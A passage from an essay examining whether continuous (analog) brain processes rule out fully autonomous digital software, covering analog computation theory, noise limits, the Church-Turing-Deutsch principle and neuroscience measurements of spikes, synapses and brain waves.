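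Ruling out every other design is probably harder still. The proofs about halting and engines cover all machines because they rely only on what the machine is supposed to achieve. The analog-digital argument starts from how one system, the brain, works. To cover every design, it would have to either derive a need for continuity from the definition of autonomy, or suppose that an autonomous program exists and use it to build something contradictory, as the halting proof does with Q and H. Stewartson's argument about lost resolution does neither.

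### The hybrid machine

A digital computer can be connected to analog sensors. A microphone, for example, produces a voltage that varies smoothly with the sound. A converter typically measures that voltage 48,000 times a second and rounds each measurement to one of 65,536 levels. The computer receives only the rounded numbers, so the sensor connects it to a continuous world without giving it infinitely precise values.

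An analog chip can keep values continuous for longer. To solve the equation for cooling tea, dx/dt = −x, the computer charges a capacitor, which stores electric charge, to one volt and then connects it to a resistor. The charge drains at a rate proportional to the amount left, so the voltage follows the equation without time steps. A converter can then read the result, or the voltage can drive a motor or another analog circuit directly, without being rounded. A more elaborate circuit can follow equations for a nerve cell and pass its output to similar circuits, while the digital part reads the invoices and stores the ledger.

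The computer can also use a physical source of random numbers. An ordinary program calculates its "random" numbers from a starting value, so the same starting value produces the same list. A physical source might amplify the jitter of electrons in a warm resistor and turn it into 0s and 1s. If autonomy needed real chance, an engineer could add a component like this.

If the first two premises are true, a hybrid machine might still reproduce the brain's continuous processes. Campero and colleagues likewise write that even if consciousness requires analog processing, that doesn't rule out neuromorphic AI, which runs on hardware modeled on the nervous system. A proponent can fairly answer that the conclusion was only about software on digital computers. But companies that sell AI agents would then face a design requirement, perhaps an expensive one, rather than a limit that no engineering could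 remove.

A proponent might reply that only living tissue has the right continuous processes. The argument would then rest on something special about living tissue rather than on continuity. Requiring every part of the machine to be continuous won't work either. Von Neumann thought the nervous system had both digital and analog parts, and if he was right, people wouldn't meet that requirement. The most promising reply is that manufactured analog parts are too noisy or unstable for the job. That could be true, but it is a claim about particular components, which engineers might improve.

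### How objections differ in level and strength

Campero and colleagues classify objections to machine consciousness by level and by degree of force. Level 1 concerns which outputs follow from which inputs, level 2 the method that produces them, and level 3 the physical makeup of the machine. One program can sort a list of names by repeatedly swapping neighbors, and another by merging shorter sorted lists. Both print the same list, so they differ at level 2 but not at level 1.

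An objection of degree 1 says that consciousness depends on something besides computation, without denying that a digital machine could have it. Degree 2 covers serious practical obstacles, and would include shortages of resources or methods. Degree 3 claims strict impossibility, which takes a contradiction or a law of physics to establish. Some of their fourteen examples are:

| Objection to digital consciousness | Level | Degree |
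|---|---|---|
| Chaotic interaction of brain, body and surroundings is not computable | 1 | 3 |
| The computation would take too long | 1 | 2 |
| Physical time matters, not just the order of steps | 2 | 1 |
| Analog processing is necessary | 2 | 3 |
| Biological organization is too complex and interwoven | 3 | 2 |
| Consciousness arises from a living system's production of itself | 3 | 1 |

The degree measures the strength of an objection's claim, regardless of the evidence for it. Analog processing has the highest degree, yet Campero and colleagues say it is still unknown whether brains compute anything a digital computer can't and, if they do, whether consciousness needs it. The same facts can also support objections at different levels. Landgrebe and Smith appeal to chaos to argue that consciousness isn't computable. Someone else could accept that it is computable and use much the same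 facts to argue that the computation has to be analog.

Only level 1 objections apply directly to working autonomy, because working autonomy is defined by what a system does. A critic who objects to a machine's method or material must also argue that it would make the results worse. This is sometimes true, for example when a method is so slow that closing one month's accounts takes a year. An objection about physical makeup can, however, apply directly to biological autonomy.

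### What the other side has to show

Failing to prove that autonomous software is impossible doesn't prove that anyone can build it. Inventors tried and failed to build perpetual motion machines for centuries before anyone could prove that the machines couldn't work. Guerzhoy rejects the proof by van Rooij and colleagues, but he says that he hasn't proved the opposite, and he agrees with them that there is no proof that AGI is "inevitable".

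Someone who claims that digital software can be fully autonomous needs a testable definition as much as the critic does. Given that definition, one working machine would prove the claim, whereas a proof of impossibility has to cover every possible machine. Without a working machine, the usual argument relies on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a conjecture which, if true, implies that some program behaves as the brain does. But the principle doesn't show how to find that program or how long it would take to run, so it could be too slow for practical work such as bookkeeping.

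## Can a continuous machine compute what a digital computer cannot?

A proponent of the analog-digital argument could prove the second premise by finding a continuous process in the brain whose results no program can calculate, and showing that human autonomy depends on those results. Mathematicians have described theoretical continuous processes that no program can calculate. The best-known examples require a physical quantity with unlimited precision, and even a little noise spoils them.

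### Computable numbers and functions

A real number is any number on the continuous number line, including those, like pi, whose decimals never end. Pi is computable because a single program can print it to any number of decimal places. Most real numbers are not computable. Every program is a finite text, so all programs, and therefore all the real numbers they compute, can be put in a numbered list. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no such list can include every real number.

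*A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* describes an uncomputable number, sometimes called the Turing number. Its *n*th binary digit is 1 if program *n* eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. The number is well defined and lies between 0 and 1, but a program that could print all its digits would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

Functions of real numbers, such as squaring, raise a further difficulty, because a program can never finish reading an input that has infinitely many digits. Mathematicians therefore call a function computable if a program can give the answer to any desired precision after reading enough of the input. For example, a program can square a number between 0 and 1 with an error below 0.001 if it has read the number to within 0.0005.

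Bournez, Graça and Pouly (2016), in *Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations*, point out that every function computable in this sense is continuous. A program therefore can't compute a rule that gives 0 for negative numbers and 1 for all others. If it knows only that its input lies within a millionth of zero, it can't yet answer, and if the input is exactly zero, no number of further digits will let it answer. They also prove that the standard model of an analog computer computes only continuous functions, so it can't compute this rule either.

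### Shannon's analog computer

Claude Shannon published that model, the general purpose analog computer, in 1941. It idealizes the differential analyser, which he had operated as a student at MIT and which Turing later used in his reply about pi. The model is a circuit of adders, multipliers, integrators and units that hold a constant. An integrator accumulates a changing quantity over time, as a tank accumulates water. If you connect two integrators in a loop and reverse the sign of one connection, their outputs are a sine and a cosine. In general, these circuits produce the solutions of differential equations in which the rate of change of each quantity is a polynomial in the quantities.

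For a long time the model looked weaker than a digital computer. Ulmann and colleagues give the example of the gamma function, which extends factorials such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 to numbers between the whole numbers. A digital computer can calculate it, but no circuit of Shannon's kind can trace it out. The comparison was unfair, because Shannon required the circuit to display the value for time *t* at time *t*, while a digital computer may work on an input for any length of time. Later mathematicians gave the circuit time as well, by supplying the input as a starting voltage and waiting for the output to settle toward the answer. Under that rule the circuit can compute the gamma function.

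It can also compute everything else a digital computer can. *Computing with Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations* (2016) states the result that Olivier Bournez and colleagues proved in 2007: on an interval whose endpoints are computable numbers, a circuit of this kind can compute a function if and only if a Turing machine can.

One half of this result is easy to believe, because a digital computer can follow the circuit's curve as it did for the cooling tea, in steps small enough to keep the error acceptable. For the other half, the circuit has to imitate a Turing machine, and the difficulty is storing a tape full of symbols in a voltage. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* explains the usual method, which turns the symbols to the right of the head into the digits of a number in base 4, with 0 written as 0 and 1 written as 2. If the next symbol is a 0, the number is at most 1/6,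 and if it is a 1, the number is at least 1/2, so the circuit can tell the two cases apart without an exact comparison. Multiplying or dividing by 4 shifts the tape by one square. Every constant in the construction is an ordinary fraction.

Bournez, Graça and Pouly extended the result to speed by measuring the length of the curve that the solution traces, which stays the same however fast the circuit moves along it. Clock time is a poor measure because you can make any of these equations run faster on paper. If you replace *t* by *eᵗ*, a calculation that took a thousand seconds finishes in about seven. A circuit can decide a question with a curve whose length grows only as a power of the question's size, such as its square or cube, if and only if a digital computer can decide it in a number of steps that also grows only as a power of that size.

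Shannon's circuit varies smoothly, so continuity alone does not give a machine more power than a program. However, the result does not cover all of physics. The *Survey* notes that these equations leave out quantum effects and general relativity.

### A weight that stores the answers

The strongest result in favor of continuous machines concerns neural networks. *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) studies networks with a fixed, finite number of units. At each step, every unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and outputs the total, or 0 if the total is negative and 1 if it is more than 1. If all the weights are fractions, such networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can. If even one weight can be irrational, then for any family of yes-or-no questions, including the halting problem, some network can answer every question in the family,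 given enough time.

For example, a weight of 0.6875 is 0.1011 in binary. The network can read these digits by repeatedly doubling the value. Whenever the result reaches 1, the network records a 1 and subtracts 1 from the result. Otherwise it records a 0.

| Step | After doubling | Digit read | Value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.375 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |

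If the weight is replaced with the Turing number, the fourth step shows whether program 4 ever stops, and the millionth step does the same for program one million. Siegelmann and Sontag's own construction is more elaborate. Their weight, written in base 9, describes an endless series of logic circuits, one for each length of question. A network of about a thousand units finds the right circuit and runs it. They leave gaps between the digits they use, for the same reason as in the coding of the tape.

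All of these answers are stored in the weight before the network starts, so the network doesn't compute them. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cabessa and Strozecki, 2023) describes the equivalent digital device, a Turing machine that can consult a second tape of "advice". If that tape holds the same digits as the weight, the machine gives the same answers. *Computational Power of Neural Networks* (Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann, 1997) showed that the power of such a network depends ultimately on how much information its weights contain. A weight of pi would add no power, because a program can calculate pi.

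A proponent therefore has to explain how an uncomputable number got into the machine. Siegelmann and Sontag reply that nature may contain such numbers. The motion of a weight on a spring depends on the spring's stiffness and on friction, and these constants may not be computable or even directly measurable. But they grant that, over any finite period, one could replace the constants with fractions and see the same qualitative behavior, so the true values matter only in the long run.

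A human life is too short to reach that long run. Suppose the bookkeeper's brain contained one of these weights and read a new digit from it every thousandth of a second. In eighty years she would use about 2.5 trillion digits, which would fit on a 320-gigabyte disk. A digital computer with that disk could match the weight's contribution for her whole life. Finding out the digits might be hopeless, but then we would lack a model of the weight, and a digital computer could still do the computation.

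### How much of the weight noise leaves

So far the network has read its weight perfectly. Suppose noise disturbs the value by 1 percent of its range. Only about a hundred levels are then far enough apart to distinguish, and since 2^6.6 is about 100, one reading yields about 6.6 binary digits, however many the weight contains. The doubling procedure has the same limit. Each doubling also doubles the error, so an error of 1 percent grows to 128 percent after seven steps, which is more than the whole range.

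Better components add precision slowly, since making the noise a thousand times smaller allows only about ten more binary digits. Reading the hundredth digit would require noise below about 10⁻³⁰ of the range. A one-picofarad capacitor charged to one volt holds only about six million extra electrons, so even without noise its charge couldn't record more than 22 or 23 digits. Averaging repeated readings of the same value also helps, but each additional digit requires four times as many readings. Going from 6.6 digits to 20 this way takes more than a hundred million readings, and the weight must not drift in the meantime.

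Siegelmann and Sontag say that their networks have a weak kind of robustness, because small enough changes to the weights or the units do not affect the computation. This holds for a computation of a given length. But a network that reads a thousand digits of a weight needs that weight to be correct to a thousand digits, and longer computations can require more, so no single amount of noise is small enough for all of them.

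Maass and Orponen formalized this difficulty in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*. They considered any analog machine that works in steps, has a bounded range of states, suffers noise at every step and gives the right answer with a probability some fixed amount above one half. They proved that, under mild conditions on the noise, such a machine can do no more than a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of states and no other memory. This holds however small the noise is, however long the machine runs and whatever real numbers it uses as weights.

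A finite automaton can check whether a string contains an even number of 1s, because it only has to store "even" or "odd", but it can't check whether a string of any length contains as many 0s as 1s, because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit. Noise imposes the same restriction on a continuous machine by blurring its memory. After reading a string, the machine is in some spread of possible states, and if two strings leave nearly the same spread, it will respond to both in the same way from then on. Blurred spreads can't differ in fine detail, so they fall into a finite number of groups.

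Mike Casey had published a special case of this result, but Maass and Orponen found a mistake in it. Casey assumed that a bounded region has room for only finitely many separate pieces, but infinitely many separate intervals fit between 0 and 1, such as those from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on. Maass and Orponen also proved that their limit is exact for some kinds of noise. For every task a finite automaton can do, some neural network does it perfectly as long as the noise never exceeds a certain size.

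Ordinary noise has no such maximum. In a bell curve, large disturbances are rare but always possible. Maass and Sontag proved that with this kind of noise, a network can't even tell reliably whether a string began with a 0 if strings can be arbitrarily long. Its answer can depend only on some fixed number of the latest symbols. At every step there is a small chance that noise will move the network from any state to any other, and over a long enough string these chances add up until the network's state no longer reliably shows how the string began.

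Digital computers have similar limits, so the result doesn't show that they are better than brains. A laptop has a fixed amount of memory, which makes it a finite automaton too, although one with an enormous number of states. Heat also disturbs its memory cells, and over unlimited time it would lose the record of how a string began. Maass and Orponen treat noisy digital machines as a special case of their model, along with networks of spiking neurons and neural networks joined to a digital register. Under their theorem, noise removes the analog machine's advantage, and a digital machine with enough memory can match its remaining abilities. The theorem requires only that the noise be greater than zero, and nobody disputes that the brain has some noise.

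### Schonbein and the need for noise

Some philosophers had used these networks to argue that thinking goes beyond what computation can explain. In *Cognition and the power of continuous dynamical systems* (2004), Whit Schonbein rejected two objections to this argument, one about representation and one about measurement, but accepted a third about noise, which is close to Novak's point about accuracy. Nerve cells communicate despite noise, so a model of them can leave out the digits that the noise scrambles.

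According to Shores's detailed summary of the paper, Schonbein considered two replies. One is that noise varies, so nobody can say in advance which digits it will corrupt or where one discrete state ends and the next begins. Schonbein answered that a system will not use information it cannot rely on. This answer is slightly incomplete, because a brain might use a digit that is right nine times out of ten. But a program can have the same error rate, so a simulation that matches the statistics would lose nothing.

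The other reply is that thinking needs the noise. Schonbein objected that we explain what people do by general rules. For example, Bob goes to the store because he wants milk and believes the store has some. If noise were a necessary part of his decision, Schonbein thought, we could no longer state such a rule, so nobody could say what Bob would do. This objection is weak, because noise helped Murray's network learn its vowels without making its answers unpredictable, and it might help Bob in a similar way. A better answer, from gwern, is that digital machines can have noise too.

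Cabessa and Strozecki discuss one case in which randomness does give a digital machine additional power. If a coin landed heads with a probability equal to the Turing number, a computer could toss it many times, count the heads to estimate the probability, and read off its digits. Ten digits would take roughly a million tosses, and twenty would take a trillion. The uncomputable number is now in the coin's bias instead of a weight, and that bias must stay exactly the same throughout. If nature did supply such a coin, an engineer could attach it to a digital computer to make a hybrid machine.

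### The wave that no program can predict

In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards published a different kind of example, in which the answers are not encoded in a constant of the machine. It uses the wave equation, which describes how sound spreads through air. A program can calculate the wave's starting shape to any precision, but no program can do the same for its shape a moment later.

A simplified version shows why. Let the wave start at rest in three-dimensional space, with the same height in every direction from a center, and let it travel one unit of distance per second. Write *f*(*r*) for its starting height at distance *r*. After one second the height at the center is

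*f*(1) + *f*′(1),

where *f*′(1) is the slope of the starting shape at distance 1. The slope comes in because the wave concentrates as it converges on the center. To predict the result, a program must therefore calculate a slope, and it is possible to build a shape whose heights are all computable but whose slope at that distance is not:

1. Run every program side by side. Each time one of them stops, add a ripple to the starting shape near distance 1. Make the first ripple at most 1/2 high, the next at most 1/4, the next at most 1/8, and so on.
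2. Let each ripple pass through height zero at distance 1, with a slope there that depends on which program stopped. The slope is 1/2 for program 1, 1/4 for program 2 and 1/8 for program 3.
3. To find the height anywhere to within a thousandth, calculate the first ten ripples. All the later ones together come to less than that.

The slope doesn't settle down in the same way. Program 3 may be the trillionth to stop, and its ripple would then be far too low to notice but would still add 1/8 to the slope. Nobody can tell when the last large addition has arrived. The total slope at distance 1 is the Turing number, so the wave's height at the center after one second is also the Turing number.

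The example depends on this roughness. If the slope of the starting shape has a continuous slope of its own, a program can calculate the starting slope, and the later wave is computable. The example also needs more than one dimension. For a stretched string released from rest, the later height at any point is the average of two starting heights, so slopes don't matter.

Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong replied in 2002 with a proof that a program can calculate the wave's later heights if it can obtain both the heights and the slopes of the starting wave to any precision. They also proved that the wave is computable when differences between waves are measured in a way that takes slopes into account. This is physically reasonable, because a steep ripple carries energy even when it is very low. On this view, Pour-El and Richards had left the starting slopes out of the program's input, and those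 slopes were already uncomputable. Weihrauch and Zhong concluded that the example probably won't help anyone build a wave computer that can compute more than a Turing machine.

An engineer who tried to build this would have to add the ripples before releasing the wave. She would need an ordinary computer to find out which program had just stopped, and so which ripple to add next. Unless she waited forever before releasing the wave, she could get back only the answers she had put in. If the unit of distance were a meter, the hundredth ripple would be at most 10⁻³⁰ meters high, far smaller than an atomic nucleus, so no material made of atoms could carry it. A stray ripple a billionth of a meter high could, if it were narrow enough, change the slope as much as the ripple for program 1 does. If she measured the final height with an error of 1 percent, she would again get six or seven binary digits.

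Ulmann and colleagues attribute the extra power of both the neural networks and the wave to unlimited precision and noise-free constants. They write that this extra power disappears once a computation has to withstand arbitrarily small disturbances, leaving exactly the power of a Turing machine.

### The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle

These results cover particular models, and the brain might use some process that none of them includes. Ruling that out requires a claim about all of physics. The Church-Turing thesis concerns what someone can work out by following a definite procedure, so it doesn't supply that claim. The *Survey* warns that people often misread the thesis as a limit on every possible machine.

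The physicist David Deutsch proposed the physical principle in 1985, in a strict form that requires the universal machine to simulate every finite physical system perfectly. Deutsch recognized that an ordinary Turing machine doesn't meet this standard, because a continuous system has more possible states than there are finite inputs to describe them, and quantum systems pose another problem. He therefore introduced the universal quantum computer, which might satisfy the principle.

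This supports the analog-digital argument only if autonomy requires a perfect simulation, and it doesn't seem to. An ordinary computer can calculate the probabilities in a quantum system to any precision, given the system's equations and enough time. Ulmann and colleagues note that quantum computers may change what a machine can compute efficiently, but not what it can compute at all. *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* (2019) gives the version of the Church-Turing thesis that is relevant to simulation within a tolerance. This version holds that a Turing machine can simulate a physical system over any fixed period if it has the starting conditions as precisely as it needs them, and random bits where necessary.

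The principle is still a conjecture. The *Survey* describes a possible exception that relies on general relativity. A computer outside a rotating black hole searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics, and sends a signal if it finds one. The search may never end. But an observer who falls into the black hole could, according to the theory, receive signals from the computer's entire infinite future within a finite time on her own clock. If no signal had arrived by then, she would know that the axioms are consistent. Physicists disagree about whether anything like this could happen. Even if it could, it wouldn't help the analog-digital argument, because the computer is digital.

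Some researchers respond to such cases by treating the principle as a law of nature and correcting any physical model that breaks it. That may be a sensible way to build models, but it isn't evidence for the principle, because they would treat any counterexample as an error in the model.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith say that modern physics doesn't support the principle, because physics has only very incomplete models of nature outside idealized settings. But they say they do not claim that a complex system's behavior is uncomputable once someone knows its dynamics. Their argument depends on the lack of a model, not on a continuous process that no program could follow.

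If the principle is true, at least in the form that allows a tolerance, some program can simulate the brain as accurately as autonomy requires, so the second premise is false as a claim about what is possible in principle. If the principle is false, the proponent still has to find a physical process that violates it and show that the brain uses that process, as Penrose tried to do with quantum physics. Campero and colleagues point out that the corresponding objection to digital consciousness also requires believing that consciousness depends on an ability to solve problems that digital systems cannot solve. For working autonomy, the proponent would have to name a task that the bookkeeper can do and no program can.

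It is hard to see what that task could be, because only infinite collections of questions can be uncomputable. No program can solve the halting problem, but for any thousand programs there is a short list of correct answers, and some program contains that list. If noise means the bookkeeper can distinguish only a finite number of situations in her lifetime, some program contains a suitable response to each of them. That program might be far too long to store, and it might be that nobody knows how to write it.

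## How finely do the brain's signals carry information?

A neuron combines continuous processes with one that is all or nothing. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts (thousandths of a volt) more negative than the fluid outside. Signals from other neurons push this voltage smoothly up and down. When it rises past a threshold, typically about 15 millivolts above rest, the neuron fires a spike, a jump in voltage that lasts about a millisecond. The spike is practically the same whether the push was strong or barely sufficient. It runs along the axon, the cell's output fiber, to the synapses, where the axon meets other neurons. There it may release packets of a chemical transmitter, whose concentration rises and falls smoothly and shifts the next cell's voltage.

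Someone who holds the first premise can therefore point to the voltage or the transmitter. They can also point to the timing of spikes. As Eliasmith notes, the interval between two spikes can have any length, so a brain that used exact intervals would be continuous in time even though each spike is all or nothing. But noise blurs all three quantities.

### Sampling a smooth signal

A digital machine records a voltage by measuring it at regular moments. According to the sampling theorem, usually credited to Harry Nyquist and Claude Shannon, these measurements can capture the signal completely, including what happens between them. You can build any smooth signal by adding sine waves of different frequencies. If a signal contains no frequency above B cycles per second (hertz, or Hz), more than 2B measurements a second determine the entire curve. Any other curve through the same points would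 have to contain frequencies above B. Sampling too slowly causes errors. If you measure a 60 Hz wave only 50 times a second, you get the same readings as from a 10 Hz wave.

No real signal stops abruptly at some highest frequency, so in practice a small error remains, and faster sampling makes it smaller. The theorem also assumes that every measurement is exact, whereas a digital machine rounds. Whether rounding matters depends on the noise already in the signal. Shannon's capacity formula of 1948 gives the largest amount of information that a noisy signal can carry reliably:

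C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is in bits per second, B is the bandwidth, or range of frequencies available, and S/N is the signal's power divided by the noise's power. Suppose a neuron's voltage has a bandwidth of 100 Hz and an S/N of 100. Then C is 100 × log₂(101), or about 670 bits per second.

You can get nearly the same figure by counting the levels that each measurement can distinguish. A bandwidth of 100 Hz allows 200 independent measurements a second. Power grows with the square of voltage, so a power ratio of 100 means the signal's swings are about ten times as large as the noise. Each measurement can then distinguish roughly ten levels, which is 3.3 bits. That gives about 660 bits a second, compared with 64,000 for an ordinary digital telephone line.

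If the noise voltage were ten times smaller, the capacity would only double, to about 1,330 bits a second. The capacity becomes infinite only when the noise is zero. The formula assumes bell-curve noise of equal strength at every frequency, so the numbers for real neurons will differ somewhat. It also covers only how much information can be sent. A digital wire could carry everything in the neuron's signal, but a program would still have to use it correctly.

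### Eliasmith's answer

Eliasmith applied this kind of reasoning to spikes and concluded that the brain is digital at the level needed to explain thinking. He started from a method that Donald MacKay and Warren McCulloch published in 1952, which divides time into short bins and marks each bin 1 if it contains a spike and 0 if it doesn't. For a neuron that fires ten times a second, bins of one millisecond allow each spike to carry at most about 8 bits. With bins of a hundredth of a millisecond, the limit rises to 14.7 bits. Making the bins ten times narrower always adds another 3.3 bits, so if exact timing mattered, a single spike could carry unlimited information.

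Noise limits how finely the brain's signals can carry information. A spike's arrival time varies by a few millionths of a second over ten centimeters of axon. Synapses add much more uncertainty, because they often fail to release transmitter and the packets they do release vary in size. Eliasmith cites measurements by Fred Rieke and colleagues in which neurons coded most efficiently with time bins 0.4 milliseconds wide and less efficiently with narrower ones. At that width, a spike carried about 3 bits. The same group found that neurons in the frog's auditory system carried up to 90 percent of the theoretical maximum when the frog heard natural sounds. Eliasmith concluded that the brain is discrete in time, with a step of about a millisecond, and also in state, since a neuron either fires or doesn't. He estimated the flow of information at about 300 bits a second.

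These grounds don't justify calling the brain digital. A chip sorts its voltages into two groups and restores them at every gate. An axon similarly restores the height of a spike as it travels, but nothing sorts the spike's timing into bins. If a bin ends at 1.0 milliseconds, spikes at 0.99 and 1.01 milliseconds fall into different bins but have practically the same effect. Eliasmith's evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that a digital record with sufficiently narrow bins captures everything another neuron could reliably detect. This still counts against the second premise, because a simulation that only has to be accurate to within a tolerance needs no more than such a record.

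### Noise in single cells and in living cortex

Some of the apparent noise comes from the rest of the brain rather than the neuron itself. In 1995, Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same electrical current into neurons in slices of rat cortex. When the current was constant, the timing of the spikes drifted apart across repetitions. When it fluctuated, as natural input does, their timing matched to within about a millisecond.

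Neurons can be nearly as reliable in a living animal. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from mice moving their whiskers against an object. More than 70 percent of the spikes came in millisecond-scale periods just after a touch. The number of spikes often varied as little as is mathematically possible. It can't always be constant, because spikes come in whole numbers. A neuron that averages half a spike per touch has to fire on some touches and stay silent on others.

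London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, estimated from recordings inside cells in living rats that one extra spike in a cortical neuron causes about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connects to. If it connects to 1,500 neurons, the chance of an extra spike in each is less than 2 percent. London and colleagues calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to anything the animal senses. They concluded that cortex probably relies mainly on how often neurons fire rather than exactly when.

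Rounding every voltage in the bookkeeper's nerve cells to the nearest millivolt would add an error of about 0.3 millivolts. Combined with the existing 2.2 millivolts of noise, this would raise the total by less than 1 percent, because the squares of independent errors add. The measurements come from rats, and the noise figure depends on a theoretical calculation, but human neurons would have to be much less noisy for this rounding to stop her from doing her job.

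London and colleagues may have mistaken a code for noise. *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* (2011) describes a model network whose output neurons add no randomness of their own, yet their spikes pass the usual statistical tests for randomness. Irregular firing therefore doesn't prove that the timing is meaningless. Studies also disagree about how often many inputs reach a neuron together, which would produce large, well-timed jumps in voltage. London and colleagues found such jumps to be very rare, whereas *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* (2022) cites recordings in which quiet periods alternate with large, brief changes in voltage. *Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns* (2021) treats it as an open question whether spike counts or spike times carry the information.

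The answer would give the second premise little support, though it would matter a great deal to neuroscientists. A spike count is a whole number, and a program can record spike times to a hundredth of a millisecond or finer. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) describes a detailed digital simulation of a piece of rat cortex that produced both unreliable and reliable spike times. Random release of transmitter made the activity diverge rapidly from one run to the next, but weak input from the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain, could temporarily make spike times reliable again.

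A single neuron can sometimes affect behavior. Rodents can detect when an experimenter electrically stimulates one neuron in the cortex, according to experiments cited in *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* (2013). A simulation therefore can't safely leave out individual neurons. But the stimulated neuron fired a whole train of spikes, so the experiments don't show that tiny fractions of a millivolt matter.

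### How many sizes a synapse can have

Spikes carry information from moment to moment, but much of what a person has learned depends on the strength of her synapses. A stronger synapse changes the next cell's voltage more. It is also usually larger, so anatomists can estimate its strength from its size. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used this relation to estimate how precisely the brain sets synaptic strength.

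Bartol and colleagues reconstructed a block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory, from electron microscope images. The block measured 6 by 6 by 5 thousandths of a millimeter and contained 449 synapses. Most sat on spines, small knobs on a neuron's input branches. In a few places, one axon formed two synapses on the same branch. The two synapses had received the same incoming spikes and belonged to the same receiving cell, so any difference in size had to come from imprecision in the cell or from measurement error. The researchers compared 17 such pairs, including some from two other rats. The sizes within a pair typically varied by 8.3 percent around their mean, compared with 39 percent when the axon's two synapses were on different branches.

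The largest spine heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. With variation of 8.3 percent, about 26 sizes fit into this range, each some 17 percent larger than the one before, which corresponds to 4.7 bits. Two sizes count as different here if an ideal observer could tell them apart 69 percent of the time. If the observer has to be right 76 percent of the time, the number of sizes falls to 23.

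Later estimates vary by method and region. *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed the same hippocampal block by sorting the spines into bins that did not overlap. It found 24 sizes, with a standard error of 5.4, and between 4.1 and 4.59 bits per synapse. *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses* (Bromer, Bartol and colleagues, 2018) found only 6.5 sizes, or 2.7 bits, in a neighboring region. Half an hour after stimulation to induce lasting strengthening, there were 12.9 sizes, or 3.7 bits.

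These figures are consistent with synapse sizes varying smoothly, as they may well do. The figure of 26 sizes is a lower estimate, because errors in the reconstruction could hide finer differences. But a 16-bit number has 65,536 values, so it could distinguish every size even if the true count were a thousand times higher. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, calculated that for realistic numbers of synapses per neuron, synapses with a few fixed strengths can store about as much information as ones with unlimited continuous strengths.

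A single spike also can't reveal a synapse's strength this precisely. Bartol and colleagues calculated that if a synapse releases transmitter for one spike in ten, it takes about 1,300 spikes to average the randomness down to 8.3 percent, or nearly 22 minutes at one spike a second. If the synapse responds to half the spikes, it takes about 145, or two and a half minutes. The brain can keep a precise long-term record this way, but a person answering a question within a second must rely on many noisy synapses at once.

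### Brain waves as analog computers

Earl Miller, Scott Brincat and Jefferson Roy of MIT's Picower Institute have proposed that an important part of the brain's computing takes place in waves rather than in individual cells. Brain waves are rhythmic rises and falls in the activity of large groups of neurons. In their 2026 theory, as the institute describes it, waves traveling across the cortex coordinate millions of neurons and compute by adding together where they meet. For example, two waves of height 1 combine into a wave of height 2 if they arrive in step. If they are a third of a cycle apart, the combined height is 1, and if they are half a cycle apart, they cancel. The combined height can take any value from 0 to 2, depending on the timing.

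Miller's group has evidence for several parts of this theory. Many neurons in the front of the cortex take part in more than one task, so something has to determine which task they serve at a given moment. In its account of a November 2025 lecture by Miller, the Picower Institute reports that waves of 15 to 35 Hz carry goals and rules and restrain faster waves of 35 to 60 Hz, which carry information from the senses. When someone recalls the day's specials at a restaurant, the slower waves weaken and the faster ones strengthen. The group has also found that three anesthetics with different chemical actions all disrupt the waves as they make the patient unconscious.

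These findings show that waves accompany the control of thought, and some suggest that the waves help cause it. The findings don't show that the brain uses the sum of two waves as the answer to a calculation. Miller says his lab still has to provide direct evidence of this and plans to look for signs of analog computation in the wave patterns.

Even if the theory is right, a digital computer should be able to reproduce the waves. The fastest ones in Miller's account have a frequency of 60 Hz, so slightly more than 120 measurements a second at each point would capture them. Since waves also extend through space, the points must be less than half a wavelength apart. The program can combine two waves by adding their measurements, which gives exactly the measurements of the combined wave. Real brain waves are less regular and depend on spikes, which contain frequencies of thousands of hertz.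 A model that included the spikes might need tens of thousands of steps a second. That rate is ordinary for digital audio, but simulating a whole brain this way could take a lot of computing power.

Miller and his colleagues also think that the electric fields produced by groups of neurons act directly on other neurons, without synapses. If they are right, this is a problem for Eliasmith's argument, which assumes that all the information relevant to thinking passes through spikes. A simulation of only spikes and synapses might then behave wrongly. The remedy is to calculate the field that the currents in all the cells produce at each point and add its effect to the voltage of the cell there. The fields are continuous, but they are noisy, and nothing known about them makes them impossible to calculate.

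Miller's theory bears closely on the ability to work autonomously, because it explains how a person keeps to a goal. It is also a theory of consciousness. One can test whether a copy has enough detail to do the bookkeeper's work by checking the accounts, but it is much harder to say how much detail a copy would need to be conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) argues that disagreement about AI consciousness is partly disagreement about which level of detail matters.

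### Putting noise to use

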